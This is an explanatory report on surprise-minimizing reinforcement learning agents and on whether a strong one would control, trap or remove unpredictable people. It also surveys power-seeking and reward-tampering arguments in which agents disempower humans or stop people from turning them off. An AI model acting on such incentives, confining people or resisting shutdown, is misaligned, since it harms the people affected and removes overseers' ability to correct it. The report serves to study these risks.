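# Would a Strong Surprise Minimizer Suppress Every Source of Disturbance?

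## What a surprise minimizer is and how it can respond to a disturbance

A surprise minimizer is an agent whose objective is to make its accumulated surprise as small as possible. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's own model assigned to what happened, so it is close to zero for a near-certain event and large for an unlikely one. The idea has roots in neuroscience, where the free-energy principle describes living things as systems that keep the surprise of what they sense low. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, have built programs that work this way. Such a program needs no task from outside, because it is rewarded for reaching situations to which its model had assigned high probability.

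Because people are hard to predict, some researchers argue that a capable surprise minimizer would have reason to control, trap or remove them. Others expect it to hide, shield itself or learn to get along with them. Much of the disagreement is about what the agent has to keep predictable and what else it could do about a disturbance.

### Surprise and entropy

Suppose an agent has one neighbour, and at every step the neighbour gardens, plays music, goes out or stays in. If the neighbour picks at random with equal chances, the best possible model gives each action a probability of 1/4, so every action produces −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits of surprise. If the neighbour instead follows a fixed routine that the agent knows, the model can put 99% on the right action, and the surprise drops to −log₂(0.99), or about 0.015 bits. Over a thousand steps, the agent accumulates 2,000 bits of surprise with the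 random neighbour and fewer than 15 with the regular one.

Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, which is also an agent's average surprise per step when its model matches the facts. It is low when a few outcomes carry most of the probability. For four outcomes, it ranges from 0 to 2 bits. A neighbour with habits but no strict routine would fall between these limits, like an example in Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), where a source that emits four letters with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of 1¾ bits per letter.

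The agent cannot eliminate the 2 bits of surprise by studying the random neighbour. Suppose it starts with a wrong model and assumes the random neighbour has the habits in Ashby's example. Its surprise is then 1, 2, 3 or 3 bits, each a quarter of the time, which averages 2.25. Watching the neighbour corrects the model and removes the extra 0.25. The other 2 bits remain however long the agent watches, because they come from the neighbour's randomness and not from an error in the model.

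Average surprise equals the entropy of what happens plus the mismatch between the model and what happens, and learning reduces only the mismatch. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, consider an agent that is still learning how its world works, and similarly divide its expected surprise about the next state into a part that more data would remove and an irreducible part. Once the agent has learned all it can, it can lower its surprise only by choosing actions that lead to less random states. So an agent that understands its neighbour perfectly can still reduce its surprise by acting on the neighbour or moving away.

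### How SMiRL works

The best-known implementation is SMiRL, short for Surprise Minimizing RL, which Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) introduced in *SMiRL*. It has two moving parts. A density model estimates how probable each state of the world is, and a policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions) learns to reach states that the density model rates as probable. Training repeats the following loop:

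1. The agent starts an episode with an empty record of states.
2. The policy picks an action, and the world moves to a new state.
3. The agent scores the new state with the density model fitted to the states seen so far in the episode. The reward is log p(state), which is surprise with the sign reversed.
4. The agent adds the new state to its record and refits the density model.
5. After the episode, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total reward rises.

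In a simple version, the density model stores only a mean and a variance for each state variable. The reward is then high for states close to the episode's average and very low for states many standard deviations from it.

The link between this reward and entropy takes one line. Write d for the distribution of states that the policy really produces at some step, and p for the density model. Then

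average surprise = −E_d[log p(s)] = H(d) + KL(d‖p) ≥ H(d).

H(d) is the entropy of the states. KL(d‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the mismatch from the neighbour example, and it is never negative. Average surprise is therefore never less than the entropy of the states, so if an agent reduces its average surprise to half a bit, the entropy of its states is at most half a bit. The two are equal when the density model fits exactly.

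The policy receives the current state, the parameters of the density model and the time step. The parameters matter for planning because the reward for a state depends on them. For example, an agent might have two possible states, indoors and outdoors, and a density model that counts visits, with one extra visit added to each so that nothing has probability zero. After six steps indoors and two outdoors, the model gives "indoors" a probability of 7/10, and another step indoors has a surprise of 0.51 bits. After ten more steps indoors, the probability is 17/20 and the surprise of a step indoors is 0.23 bits. The reward for being indoors has changed because the agent's history has changed the model. A policy that received only the current state could not account for this change. With the model's parameters as input, the policy can take into account that an action now makes later states less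 surprising, which in effect lets the agent plan to form a habit.

SMiRL minimizes H(d), the entropy of the distribution of states an agent visits, whereas an older line of work maximizes it. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) proposes that an agent with no reward should learn a policy that spreads its visits over the states as evenly as possible. More recently, *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk and Kamoski, 2026) presents a more efficient way to compute such policies.

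Because of this reversal, SMiRL does something interesting only where the world changes by itself. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) found that whether an agent should minimize or maximize entropy depends on how much entropy its environment has to begin with. Two of their test worlds are ten-by-ten grids. In one, a maze, nothing moves except the agent, so an agent that stays still sees the same state a hundred times in a row and cannot do better. In the other, butterflies move at random, and the agent has to catch them to stop the movement. Berseth and colleagues intended SMiRL for changing worlds like this from the start. The question about disturbances also assumes such a world, since a static one has nothing to suppress.

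### What has to stay predictable

So far the word "state" has been ambiguous. An agent rarely sees the whole world, so its designers have to choose which target variable to score: what its sensors register, what it believes about the parts it cannot see, or the state of the world itself. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with an agent in a landscape that contains trees, weather and a wandering goat.

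An agent scored on its observations looks for a spot where little happens and stays there. If the goat is out of view, its behavior doesn't affect the score, so the agent has no need to stop it.

An agent scored on the certainty of its beliefs cannot solve the problem by looking away, because it would no longer know where the goat is. It has to find the goat and keep track of it, or make it easier to track. The goat can still move, as long as its movements are predictable. If it walked the same circuit every day, the agent could remain certain of its position.

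An agent scored on the state of the world also has a reason to stop the circuit. In the example, it first finds the goat, then builds a fence around it, and finally builds a house to create an area where the weather hardly varies. The fence and the house are large changes to the landscape, so this objective already differs from a low-impact one. An agent with limited senses cannot measure the state of the world, so Rhinehart and colleagues instead average the agent's beliefs over the whole episode and reward it for keeping that average concentrated on few states.

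As the contrast between the goat's circuit and the fence shows, "predictable" can mean either easy to forecast from what came just before or common overall. Suppose the neighbour with the fixed routine repeats four actions in strict order: garden, music, out, in. A model that forecasts each action from the last one will have almost no surprise once it has learned the order. A density model that records only how often each action occurs will assign each a probability of one quarter, so its surprise will stay at 2 bits per step, the same as for the random neighbour. SMiRL works like the density model, because it scores states by how usual they are. An agent built that way can't reduce its surprise by learning the routine, and its surprise will be low only if the neighbour keeps doing the same thing.

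How much the targets differ depends on the sensors. *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino and Restelli, 2024) studies agents that maximize entropy and proves upper and lower bounds on how well the entropy of observations approximates the entropy of the true states. The bounds depend only on properties of the observation function, the rule that connects the state of the world to what the sensors register. The targets are in effect the same for an agent that sees everything clearly, but for one with a narrow field of view, pursuing different targets can lead to opposite behaviour. A companion paper, *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a rescue robot that should search a whole terrain but can raise the entropy of its observations by swinging its camera around. The equivalent for a robot that minimizes entropy would be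 to point its camera at a wall.

Scoring beliefs closes that loophole but opens another, which the same paper describes as a "hallucination problem". An agent rewarded for varied beliefs has an incentive to stay uncertain, because uncertainty looks like variety. The corresponding weakness of a surprise minimizer is ignorance. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that their agent has no incentive to control an object that its model does not represent, and that an agent that never encounters moving objects could choose not to move. They therefore train a separate policy to explore where the model is still poor.

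### Disturbances and the four responses

The notion of a disturbance is older than any of these programs. Ashby's book describes regulation in terms of a source of disturbances, a set of essential variables that have to stay within limits, and whatever stands between them. For a heated water bath, the essential variable is the temperature, which should stay between 36 and 37°C, and the disturbances include cold draughts and cold flasks. A good regulator blocks the flow of variety from the disturbances to the essential variable, so someone who reads only the thermometer of a good bath can't tell what happened to it that day.

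Blocking can take very different forms. Ashby puts the tortoise at one extreme, because its shell passively reduces the effect of a great range of blows and bites to almost nothing. The fencer without armour is at the other extreme, and has to watch the opponent, anticipate each thrust and parry it. Both keep their blood volume unchanged without removing the attacker.

A surprise minimizer is an agent that tries to keep a target variable predictable. It can respond to a disturbance in four ways. It can avoid the disturbance by going elsewhere, as an agent with a noisy neighbour does when it moves house. It can stay where it is and shield itself, with something like a thick wall or a tortoise's shell. It can learn to predict the disturbance, as a fencer does in addition to parrying. Or it can suppress the source, by stopping the neighbour, locking them in or getting rid of them. Ashby gives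 another example of suppression, in which the occupant of a room hangs up flypaper to keep the number of flies at or near zero.

The shelter example from SMiRL illustrates shielding and shows why planning matters. An agent exposed to storms can build a shelter, which keeps the weather from reaching it but doesn't stop the storm. Building is surprising because it takes the agent through unfamiliar states. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent experiences 2 bits of surprise per step in the storm, 5 bits per step during the 20 steps of building, and none once sheltered. Building then adds 60 bits compared with staying in the storm, and the agent makes up the difference after 30 steps in the shelter. An agent that looks a thousand steps ahead therefore builds at once, while one that looks only ten steps ahead never builds.

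Ashby also proved a limit on what counter-moves can achieve, which he called the law of requisite variety. Measure the variety of the disturbances and the variety of the regulator's moves in bits. Then the variety left in the outcome is at least the first minus the second. The random neighbour produces 2 bits. An agent with two counter-moves has 1 bit, so at least 1 bit gets through whatever its strategy, and it needs four counter-moves before it can hope for zero. (The law in this form assumes that nothing in the surroundings dampens the disturbance of its own accord: with the counter-move held fixed, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes.)

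Ashby lists some options for a regulator that has too few moves. It can accept a lower standard, acquire more moves, or discover that the disturbances vary less than they seemed to because they follow some regularity, as the neighbour's routine does. Regularity is also why prediction is useful. These options all take the source of the disturbances as given. Suppression instead reduces the variety at the source, but only an agent with enough power over its surroundings can do this. Such an agent will usually also have more counter-moves and better models, so greater capability makes suppression both easier and less necessary. Ashby's law alone does not settle which effect is larger.

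### The question

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing interference, because these help with almost any goal. The worry about surprise minimizers is similar, since the agent would lock up its neighbour to get fewer bits of surprise, not because anyone rewards it for doing so. But this worry is narrower because it starts from one particular objective. And when the target variable is the state of the world, holding other things still is close to being the objective itself rather than a means to it.

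A "strong" surprise minimizer is one that plans over long horizons, models its surroundings well and can change them at large scale. Existing experiments don't test such agents directly. They use small agents in simple simulated worlds, which have hidden from moving things or stopped them, depending on the target variable. A weak agent that leaves its neighbour alone may do so only because it lacks the means to suppress it.

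"Every" is the more demanding of the two, because the claim would be false even if an agent had good reason to suppress many disturbances but not all. For it to be true, suppressing each source must leave the agent with less surprise than avoiding it, shielding against it or predicting it, counting the surprise that suppression itself would cause. This must hold for the storm, the goat and a neighbour who might fight back.

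## The case that it would control or remove unpredictable actors

A surprise minimizer could turn on its neighbours without any hostility towards them, simply because they add bits to its total. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Other agents are a large and lasting source of surprise. This is a claim about the world, provided that the target variable covers what those agents do.
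2. The objective gives their freedom no weight. This is about the objective.
3. Greater ability lowers the cost of controlling them. This is about the world.
4. A long horizon repays an early cost. This is about both: the designers choose how many future steps count, but whether control lasts that long is a fact about the world.
5. Controlling or removing other agents therefore becomes attractive.

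Designers can rewrite an objective, but they can only investigate whether a claim about the world is true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes an AI system's capabilities from its propensity to use them in ways that conflict with human intentions, and treats both as necessary for people to lose control of it. In this argument, premise 3 is about capability, and the objective supplies the propensity.

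"Attractive" could mean only that the agent has some incentive to control some actors, which other considerations may outweigh, or it could mean that the agent would suppress every source of disturbance. The four premises support the weaker conclusion quite directly. They don't establish the stronger one, because none of them covers how control compares with hiding, shielding or learning to predict.

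### How much surprise people cause

Real people are much less random than the neighbour who picks among four actions with equal chances. *Limits of predictability in human mobility*, a 2010 paper in *Science*, measured the entropy of mobile phone users' movements and found a potential predictability of 93%, meaning that an ideal forecaster could name the right location that often. Suppose the other 7% is spread evenly over nine other places. The average surprise is then about 0.59 bits per step, less than a third of what the random neighbour causes. That is little for one person, but a million people moving independently would produce 590,000 bits per step, and moving around is only one of the things people do. (People who travel together cause less, since the position of one gives away the position of the other.)

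Much of the remainder comes from exploration. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes mobility records in which maximum predictability fell roughly linearly as people visited more places. It also describes a simple forecaster that uses only a person's current location and gets close to 93% of the theoretical limit. Such models predict routine movements well but do badly on places new to the person.

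It is harder to say whether the surprise would last. A strong agent keeps learning, so only the irreducible part of its surprise would remain. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) compared choices in long games, where a discovery could still be useful later, with choices in short ones. Neural networks found structure that a simpler statistical model had missed, but choices in the long games were still less predictable than those in the short ones. The researchers do not take this as proof of true randomness, since factors they did not measure could produce the same pattern even if every choice were deterministic.

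Forecasting is also improving. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo et al., 2026) presents Chiron, a model that predicts individual behaviour up to 28.4% better, in relative terms, than leading general-purpose language models. People would therefore surprise a strong agent less than they surprise today's models, though nobody knows how much less.

A defender of premise 1 has two replies. One is that knowing what drives people isn't enough to predict them. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, argues that an observer who knows exactly what an agent optimizes would still need the entire record of its past experience to predict it. People's behavior could then follow strict laws and still be very hard to predict.

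The other reply is stronger, but it holds only for some objectives. SMiRL scores states by how usual they are, so it gains nothing from learning a routine, such as the neighbour's four actions repeated in strict order. For such an agent, premise 1 would still stand even if human behaviour turned out to be fully predictable.

### What the objective leaves out

Premise 2 is easy to check, because the formula is short. For the agent with the goat and the fence, Rhinehart and colleagues write q for the agent's current belief and q̄ for the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. The main reward they propose is

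reward = −KL(q‖q̄) = E_q[log q̄ − log q].

Both quantities describe the agent's own beliefs, and there is no term for what happens to anyone else.

Saying that other people's freedom has "no weight" in the score understates the problem, because that freedom can increase surprise. Someone who can do n different things can cause an average surprise of up to log₂ n bits per step. The maximum is 2 bits with four options, 1 bit with two, and zero with one, so each halving of a person's options lowers it by one bit. People who keep to their habits cause little surprise, but an agent that can't rely on those habits has a reason to take their options away.

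Designers could choose a different objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes one that rewards an AI system for the power people have, and a system that pursued it would by definition not disempower them. Problems noted in the paper include possible strategic manipulation of people's beliefs and a system that sometimes refuses to let people pause it. Premise 2 is true of the surprise minimizers described so far, but an agent that also valued human freedom would no longer be a pure surprise minimizer.

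Active inference, the theory of action that grew out of the free-energy principle, makes this less clear-cut. It measures surprise against the states an organism prefers, so a body temperature of 30°C counts as surprising for a human however steady it is. If an agent's built-in expectations included neighbours who come and go as they please, an empty street would surprise it. SMiRL lacks this protection because it starts each episode with an empty record and learns what is normal from what happens. If it kept its neighbour locked up for long enough, it would come to treat the confinement as normal.

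### What control costs and when it pays

The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled a talk from around 1950 in which John von Neumann described what large computers might do for meteorology. Dyson paraphrased the plan as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Unstable Quotes*). Premise 3 extends the second sentence to people, and it depends on how many resources it would take to control them.

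*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) states that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to change them, because its reward usually depends on what they do. The influence can be mild. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots on a weighted sum of two rewards, one for the task and one for keeping another agent's strategy from changing between encounters.

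In a driving simulation, a robot driving a fast car has to pass a slow one before a hazard in the middle lane. If the robot moves to the left lane early enough, the slow driver moves right at the next encounter, and the two settle into a convention. Otherwise the slow driver cuts into whichever lane the robot used last. The robot with the added stability reward was the only one in the comparison that learned to avoid all collisions, and it controlled the other driver just by changing lanes early.

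The experiment supports premise 3 only in part. Wang and colleagues note that stabilizing another agent is not always easy or even possible, and they leave open how a robot should do it with people. SMiRL, which they included for comparison, often failed to stabilize the other agent consistently. The case for removal is also weaker when the other agent is easy to influence, because an agent that can get a driver to stay in the right-hand lane gains little by removing the driver.

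Premise 4 uses the same arithmetic as the shelter in the storm. Suppose that locking up the random neighbour causes 500 bits of surprise through the struggle and its aftermath, then saves 2 bits per step. The agent breaks even after 250 steps. For the phone user, who causes 0.59 bits per step, it needs about 850. An agent that counts only the next hundred steps would leave both of them alone, while one that counts a million would lock up both if it had no better option. If greater ability halves the surprise caused by the struggle and its aftermath, the agent breaks even in half the time, so premises 3 and 4 reinforce each other. The calculation assumes that the neighbour stays locked up and that nobody attempts a rescue.

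### What its proponents claim

The oldest version of the idea comes from research on planning and is not about danger. Researchers had assumed that an agent looks for regularities in the world and exploits them. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, observed that an agent that stays in one place for a long time can also create and maintain them. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, had already asked what it would mean for an agent to impose order on its surroundings to learn more effectively.

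In 1995 Hammond, Converse and Grass listed the kinds of stability that an agent can enforce. Sotala (2016), in *Simplifying the environment*, quotes six:

- Stability of location: the drinking glasses end up in the same place every time someone does the dishes.
- Stability of schedule: dinner is at the same time every day, so nobody has to plan around it.
- Stability of resource availability: the agent keeps enough of a supply that its usual plans don't fail for lack of it.
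- Stability of satisfaction: the agent pursues certain goals together, like people who stop at the grocery store on the way home from work.
- Stability of plan use: the agent reuses a familiar plan, as one of the three does by always booking late flights to and from conferences.
- Stability of cues: a paper left on the desk reminds its owner to read it the next day.

Several of these are habits the agent imposes on itself. Other people hardly appear in the list except as participants in regular meetings, which they presumably agreed to attend. Hammond and his co-authors therefore support a claim even weaker than the weak conclusion. They show that agents with ordinary goals benefit from a more orderly world, but they don't discuss controlling anyone who disturbs it.

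Sotala extends the idea of household order to instrumental convergence, proposing that agents with almost any goal have reason to simplify their environment so that it becomes more predictable in a way that suits the goal. An environment with fewer interacting parts is easier to predict and takes less computation to navigate. Sotala's examples include buildings with a controlled indoor climate, insurance, and the layers of abstraction programmers use to hide details from themselves. Sotala also cites the Go program AlphaGo, which supposedly gave up points to make a game easier to calculate, but later conceded that there was no formally citable source for this. Sotala also accepted a reader's objection that risk aversion alone could explain the insurance example.

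Sotala's conclusion is weak and has an exception. A losing Go player will sometimes complicate the game in the hope that the opponent loses track. An AI that could handle complexity better than its competitors would likewise have an incentive to preserve or increase it. This exception could apply even to a surprise minimizer, although added complexity directly raises its surprise, because what is complex for an opponent need not be complex for the agent. An encrypted message looks random to everyone except the people with the key. Similarly, a surprise minimizer could make itself very hard for others to predict while its own surprise stayed low.

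Sotala also considers whether an AI trying to take over the world would simplify it, but notes that destruction can make a world harder to understand, because it replaces patterns people have already studied with conditions nobody has studied. This is especially true for a surprise minimizer. It would have built its model of a city by watching people go to work, repair the roads and keep the power on. If it removed the people, much of what it had learned would no longer apply, and the surprise of finding out what happens in an abandoned city would count against it.

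Rhinehart and colleagues come closest to making this argument about a surprise minimizer itself. They consider several robots that all run their method in the same environment, as a case where deploying it might be undesirable. Each robot would likely learn to trap or disable the others, because that would sharply reduce its uncertainty about them. Without safeguards, a robot may also trap or destroy living things in the environment, unless it expects cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more.

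The warning is about rewards that draw the agent's beliefs towards what has been usual so far. An agent rewarded only for certainty would tolerate a goat that walks the same circuit every day. The researchers say trouble between robots is "likely" but only that harm to living things "may" occur. They tested neither case, since the moving things in their experiments were simulated particles, boxes and monsters. They again reach only the weak conclusion, because the agent might cooperate instead if it estimated that cooperation would bring less uncertainty. The objective also barely distinguishes trapping from destroying. A goat in a small pen causes slightly more surprise than a dead one, so something as minor as the price of a fence could decide which the agent prefers.

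### Power-seeking from a drive to reduce uncertainty

Active inference gives a shorter argument for instrumental convergence. An active inference agent picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which is roughly the surprise and uncertainty it expects to face. Over an open-ended lifetime, it can keep improving by planning farther ahead and carrying out its plans more reliably, so more ability is useful to it whatever states it prefers. This argument explains why the agent would want to become more capable, but it doesn't show which actors the agent would control.

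Some versions of the argument use empowerment, a measure of how far an agent's actions determine what happens next. Empowerment is the entropy of the next state minus the entropy that remains once the action is known, maximized over the possible mixes of actions. Suppose an agent has two buttons, each of which lights its own lamp. Its empowerment is 1 bit. If a neighbour swaps the wires at random a quarter of the time, the agent's empowerment falls to 0.19 bits, and at half of the time it falls to zero. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has a reason to keep the neighbour away from the wires, but not to freeze the whole world, because an agent with only one possible future also has zero empowerment.

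Kapelko attributes several classic instrumental goals to an agent's drives: absence of interference and resource acquisition to empowerment, and self-preservation to empowerment and curiosity together. Kapelko admits that the underlying definition of agency has rather weak formal grounds. The agent also seeks out situations it predicts badly, so it is at most distantly related to SMiRL.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, start from AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and maximizes expected reward. They recast its planning as minimizing expected free energy and conclude that a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open can lead directly to power-seeking, even when power brings no immediate reward. The work is conceptual, contains no experiments and assumes unlimited computing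 power.

The derivation also has a gap. Hayashi and Takahashi show that as the agent learns, a lower bound on its empowerment rises towards the true value. That doesn't show that the agent moves to situations where the true value is higher, which is what seeking power would mean. Even taken at face value, their conclusion is only that such an agent may come into conflict with human interests, which is a weaker claim than that it would suppress everything unpredictable.

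### From some actors to every source

The arguments that come nearest to the strong conclusion are about agents that maximize reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent may conclude that the reward signal itself matters, rather than what the signal was meant to indicate. The agent would then have an incentive to take control of the signal.

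The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives a popular version of the argument. A camera reads a number between 0 and 1 from a box, and the agent's goal is for the camera to read 1 forever. The agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from threats such as asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, so it never has enough. If it can gain enough power to outcompete people for energy, they will have none left to live on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that an AI that seized control of its own reward would want to stop people from turning it off, which might lead it to disempower or eliminate them.

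This reasoning also applies well to a surprise minimizer. Suppose the neighbour now follows a known routine and departs from it, in one particular way, once in a thousand steps. The average surprise is only about 0.011 bits per step. If the agent could make the departures ten times rarer, it would save about 0.01 bits per step, or nearly 10,000 bits over a million steps. An agent with a long enough horizon would therefore gain from dealing with even very small disturbances, and it would never reach a point where the remaining ones didn't matter.

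But an agent can have a reason to deal with every disturbance without having a reason to suppress every source. In the camera example, the agent builds a fortress, which this report calls shielding. People die because the fortress takes all the energy, and they would die even if they were perfectly predictable. An agent might suppress people who could meddle with the camera, and perhaps it could divert an asteroid. Suppressing the sources of cosmic rays would be much harder because many are far outside the solar system, so the practical defense is a thicker wall.

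## The case that it would withdraw, adapt or cooperate instead

An agent that is well enough shielded from people may have no reason to do anything about them. Critics of the free-energy principle go further and say that a pure surprise minimizer would find the dullest place it could and stay there. They mean this as an objection to a theory of the brain, because animals don't live that way, but if this is true of machines, people have less to fear from them. Defenders of the principle think an agent with suitable built-in expectations would leave the dull place, explore, and learn to predict others by sharing a model with them.

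### The dark room

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the puzzle as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a philosopher (Clark) and a physicist (Friston, who developed the free-energy principle).

The theorist asks where an agent's probabilities come from. If the agent doesn't interpret its sensations, and takes the probability of each one to be how often it has occurred, it can minimize surprise by blocking its senses or by going to the nearest dark room and never moving again. If the agent may interpret the world in any way it likes, the dark room is no longer attractive, but the theory then rules out no behaviour, since any behaviour counts as surprise reduction under some interpretation.

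Withdrawal is an absurd account of how animals behave, but it is close to the truth for SMiRL, which estimates what is normal from what has happened so far. If a SMiRL agent's score covers only what its sensors register, and it can reach a quiet place, few strategies will score better than hiding there. Some trained agents have done this.

The problem also turns up when people build active inference agents. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that prefers the transitions its world model predicts with the most certainty. Under the usual rule for choosing actions, such an agent would stay in the region it already predicts best. The proposed remedy is a scaling parameter that, during an exploratory phase, makes the agent choose actions likely to improve its model.

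Hunger wouldn't by itself make a pure surprise minimizer leave a dark room, because hunger is easy to predict. Sun and Firestone made this point in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), drawing on the philosopher Colin Klein, whose forecast for someone lying there with eyes shut is "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". A robot could predict its falling battery just as well, so it wouldn't leave even to recharge unless its model rated a low battery as improbable.

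### Why a hiding agent would threaten few people

The random neighbour adds 2 bits of surprise per step for as long as the agent can see or hear the neighbour. Once the agent has shut the door, the neighbour adds none, whether free or locked up, so suppression would only add surprise through the struggle. This holds however many people live outside and however unpredictable they are. The agent needs a room and perhaps some power, so it competes with people for very little.

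This reassurance applies only to agents scored on their observations, because hiding doesn't help an agent that has to keep track of the goat or fence it in.

Even an agent scored on its observations needs to keep its room, and other people own the building, supply the power and might open the door. As with the neighbour who seldom broke routine, a strong agent with a long horizon gains from making even rare visits rarer. It would have no reason to oppose most of humanity, but it would have some reason to deal with the people who control its building and power.

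An agent in a dark room may still be active. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends the dark-room idea to any AI agent that has found a high-reward state and acts to remain in it. In its example, a laundry agent rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes might soil the clean ones so that it can go on washing. A surprise minimizer prefers a quieter state, but may still need to do a good deal to maintain it.

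### How active inference leads the agent out

Friston answers in the dialogue that an unvarying stream of sensations can still be surprising, because surprise depends on the model as well as on the sensations. A creature that expects a busy world would find a dark room surprising and leave. Cave-dwelling animals expect darkness, so a dark room suits them. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* likewise notes that humans don't expect to spend long in dark rooms, though a bat might.

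Active inference turns this into mathematics. An agent usually can't calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to consider every hidden state of the world that could have produced what it observes. It works with free energy instead:

F = KL(q(s)‖p(s|o)) − log p(o).

Here o is the observation, s is the hidden state of the world, and q is the agent's belief about s. The first term measures how far the agent's belief is from the best one it could hold given the observation. The second term, −log p(o), is the surprise. Because the first term is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise, so an agent that lowers its free energy lowers an upper bound on its surprise. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) bases a theory of AI alignment on active inference, with free energy in this form.

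Free energy concerns an observation the agent already has. To compare plans, the agent needs a score for observations it has yet to make, and active inference uses the expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, split it into two terms:

G(π) = −E[log p̃(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o)‖q(s|π))].

Here, π is a plan, and E is the average over everything the agent predicts might happen if it follows that plan. The distribution p̃(o) represents the agent's built-in expectations, which also serve as its preferences, so it gives high probability to the observations the agent is meant to end up with. The first term is therefore surprise measured against those expectations. In the second term, q(s|π) is the agent's belief about the world before it looks and q(s|o) is its belief afterwards, so the divergence between them is the information the agent expects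 to gain. The agent picks the plan with the lowest G, so it prefers plans that it expects to bring little surprise and a lot of information.

Suppose an agent in a dark room can stay there or visit a neighbour, who it thinks is equally likely to be in or out. It chooses the option with the lower G, which is expected surprise minus expected information gain. Its built-in expectations assign 1/4 to darkness, 1/2 to finding the neighbour in and 1/4 to finding the house empty. If it stays, its surprise is 2 bits and it learns nothing, so G = 2. If it visits, its average surprise is 1.5 bits (1 if the neighbour is in, 2 if not) and it gains 1 bit of information by learning which is true, so G = 0.5 and the agent goes out. With expectations of 3/4 for darkness and 1/8 for each of the others, G would be about 0.4 for staying and 3 − 1 = 2 for visiting, so the agent would stay in.

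*Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, relies on the second term in its reply to Sun and Firestone. Leaving the room raises prediction error for a while, but what the agent learns outside lets it keep prediction error lower later. An agent that wants few surprises in the long run should therefore be curious now.

This kind of curiosity can run out. If the neighbour never moves, a second call yields no information, and only the agent's expectations can still give it a reason to call. A strong agent that has already learned most of what it can about its surroundings would have less reason to explore. But a neighbour who keeps doing new things remains a source of information.

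It is easiest to see in another arrangement of the same quantity, which *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) uses, here in matching notation:

G(π) = E[log q(s|π)/p̃(s)] + E[log 1/q(o|s,θ)] − E[log q(θ|o,s)/q(θ|s)].

The first term, risk, measures how much the states the plan leads to differ from the states the agent expects to be in. The second, ambiguity, is how uncertain the agent would be about what it would observe even if it knew the state. Someone in a dark room can reduce it by switching on the light. The third, novelty, is how much the agent expects to learn about θ, the parameters of its own model. It is subtracted because learning lowers the score.

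If an active inference agent sees the random neighbour clearly and has nothing left to learn about the neighbour's habits, only risk remains. Suppose the agent's built-in expectations give each of the four actions a probability of 1/4. A free neighbour then matches them perfectly, and the risk is zero. A neighbour locked indoors does only one of the four things, and the risk is 2 bits. The agent could therefore have a reason to unlock the door, whereas SMiRL would favour keeping the neighbour locked in.

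### Whether the expectations do all the work

With different expectations, the same formula gives the opposite result. If the agent expects the neighbour to stay in with 97% probability and to take each of the other actions with 1%, the risk is about 3 bits when the neighbour is free and about 0.04 bits when the neighbour is locked up, so the agent has a reason to lock the neighbour up.

Friston, Thornton and Clark include an example of how far such differences can go. The theorist imagines four camera robots at a football stadium, all of which minimize surprise but calculate probabilities differently. Each has a pink patch in the corner of its picture:

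- The first, which expects solid objects in ordinary light, moves about to sharpen the edges of the patch and crashes into a barrier.
- The second expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing.
- The third finds untextured patches improbable and wanders off until it comes across a tartan flag in a back room.
- The fourth understands football well enough to recognise a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

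None of the four robots tries to remove the elephant. But the theorist could have added a fifth that does, and it would have minimized surprise just as the others do. Friston replies that for any given environment, one model has the lowest average free energy, and evolution or a designer would select it. That may explain why animals have the expectations they have. It is less reassuring about an artificial agent, because a model could also achieve low free energy by keeping its environment simple.

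*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), which presents the theory sympathetically, states that any scheme for optimizing an objective can count as surprise minimization if its optimal values become the agent's preferences. A chess program, a thermostat and a tyrant would then all be surprise minimizers, so we could not infer from that label how any of them treats others.

Sun and Firestone see the same weakness in the psychology. They argue that if people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger there, then by the same reasoning people dance because they predict that they won't stand still. They compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that this kind of explanation could be given for any behaviour and so doesn't explain any.

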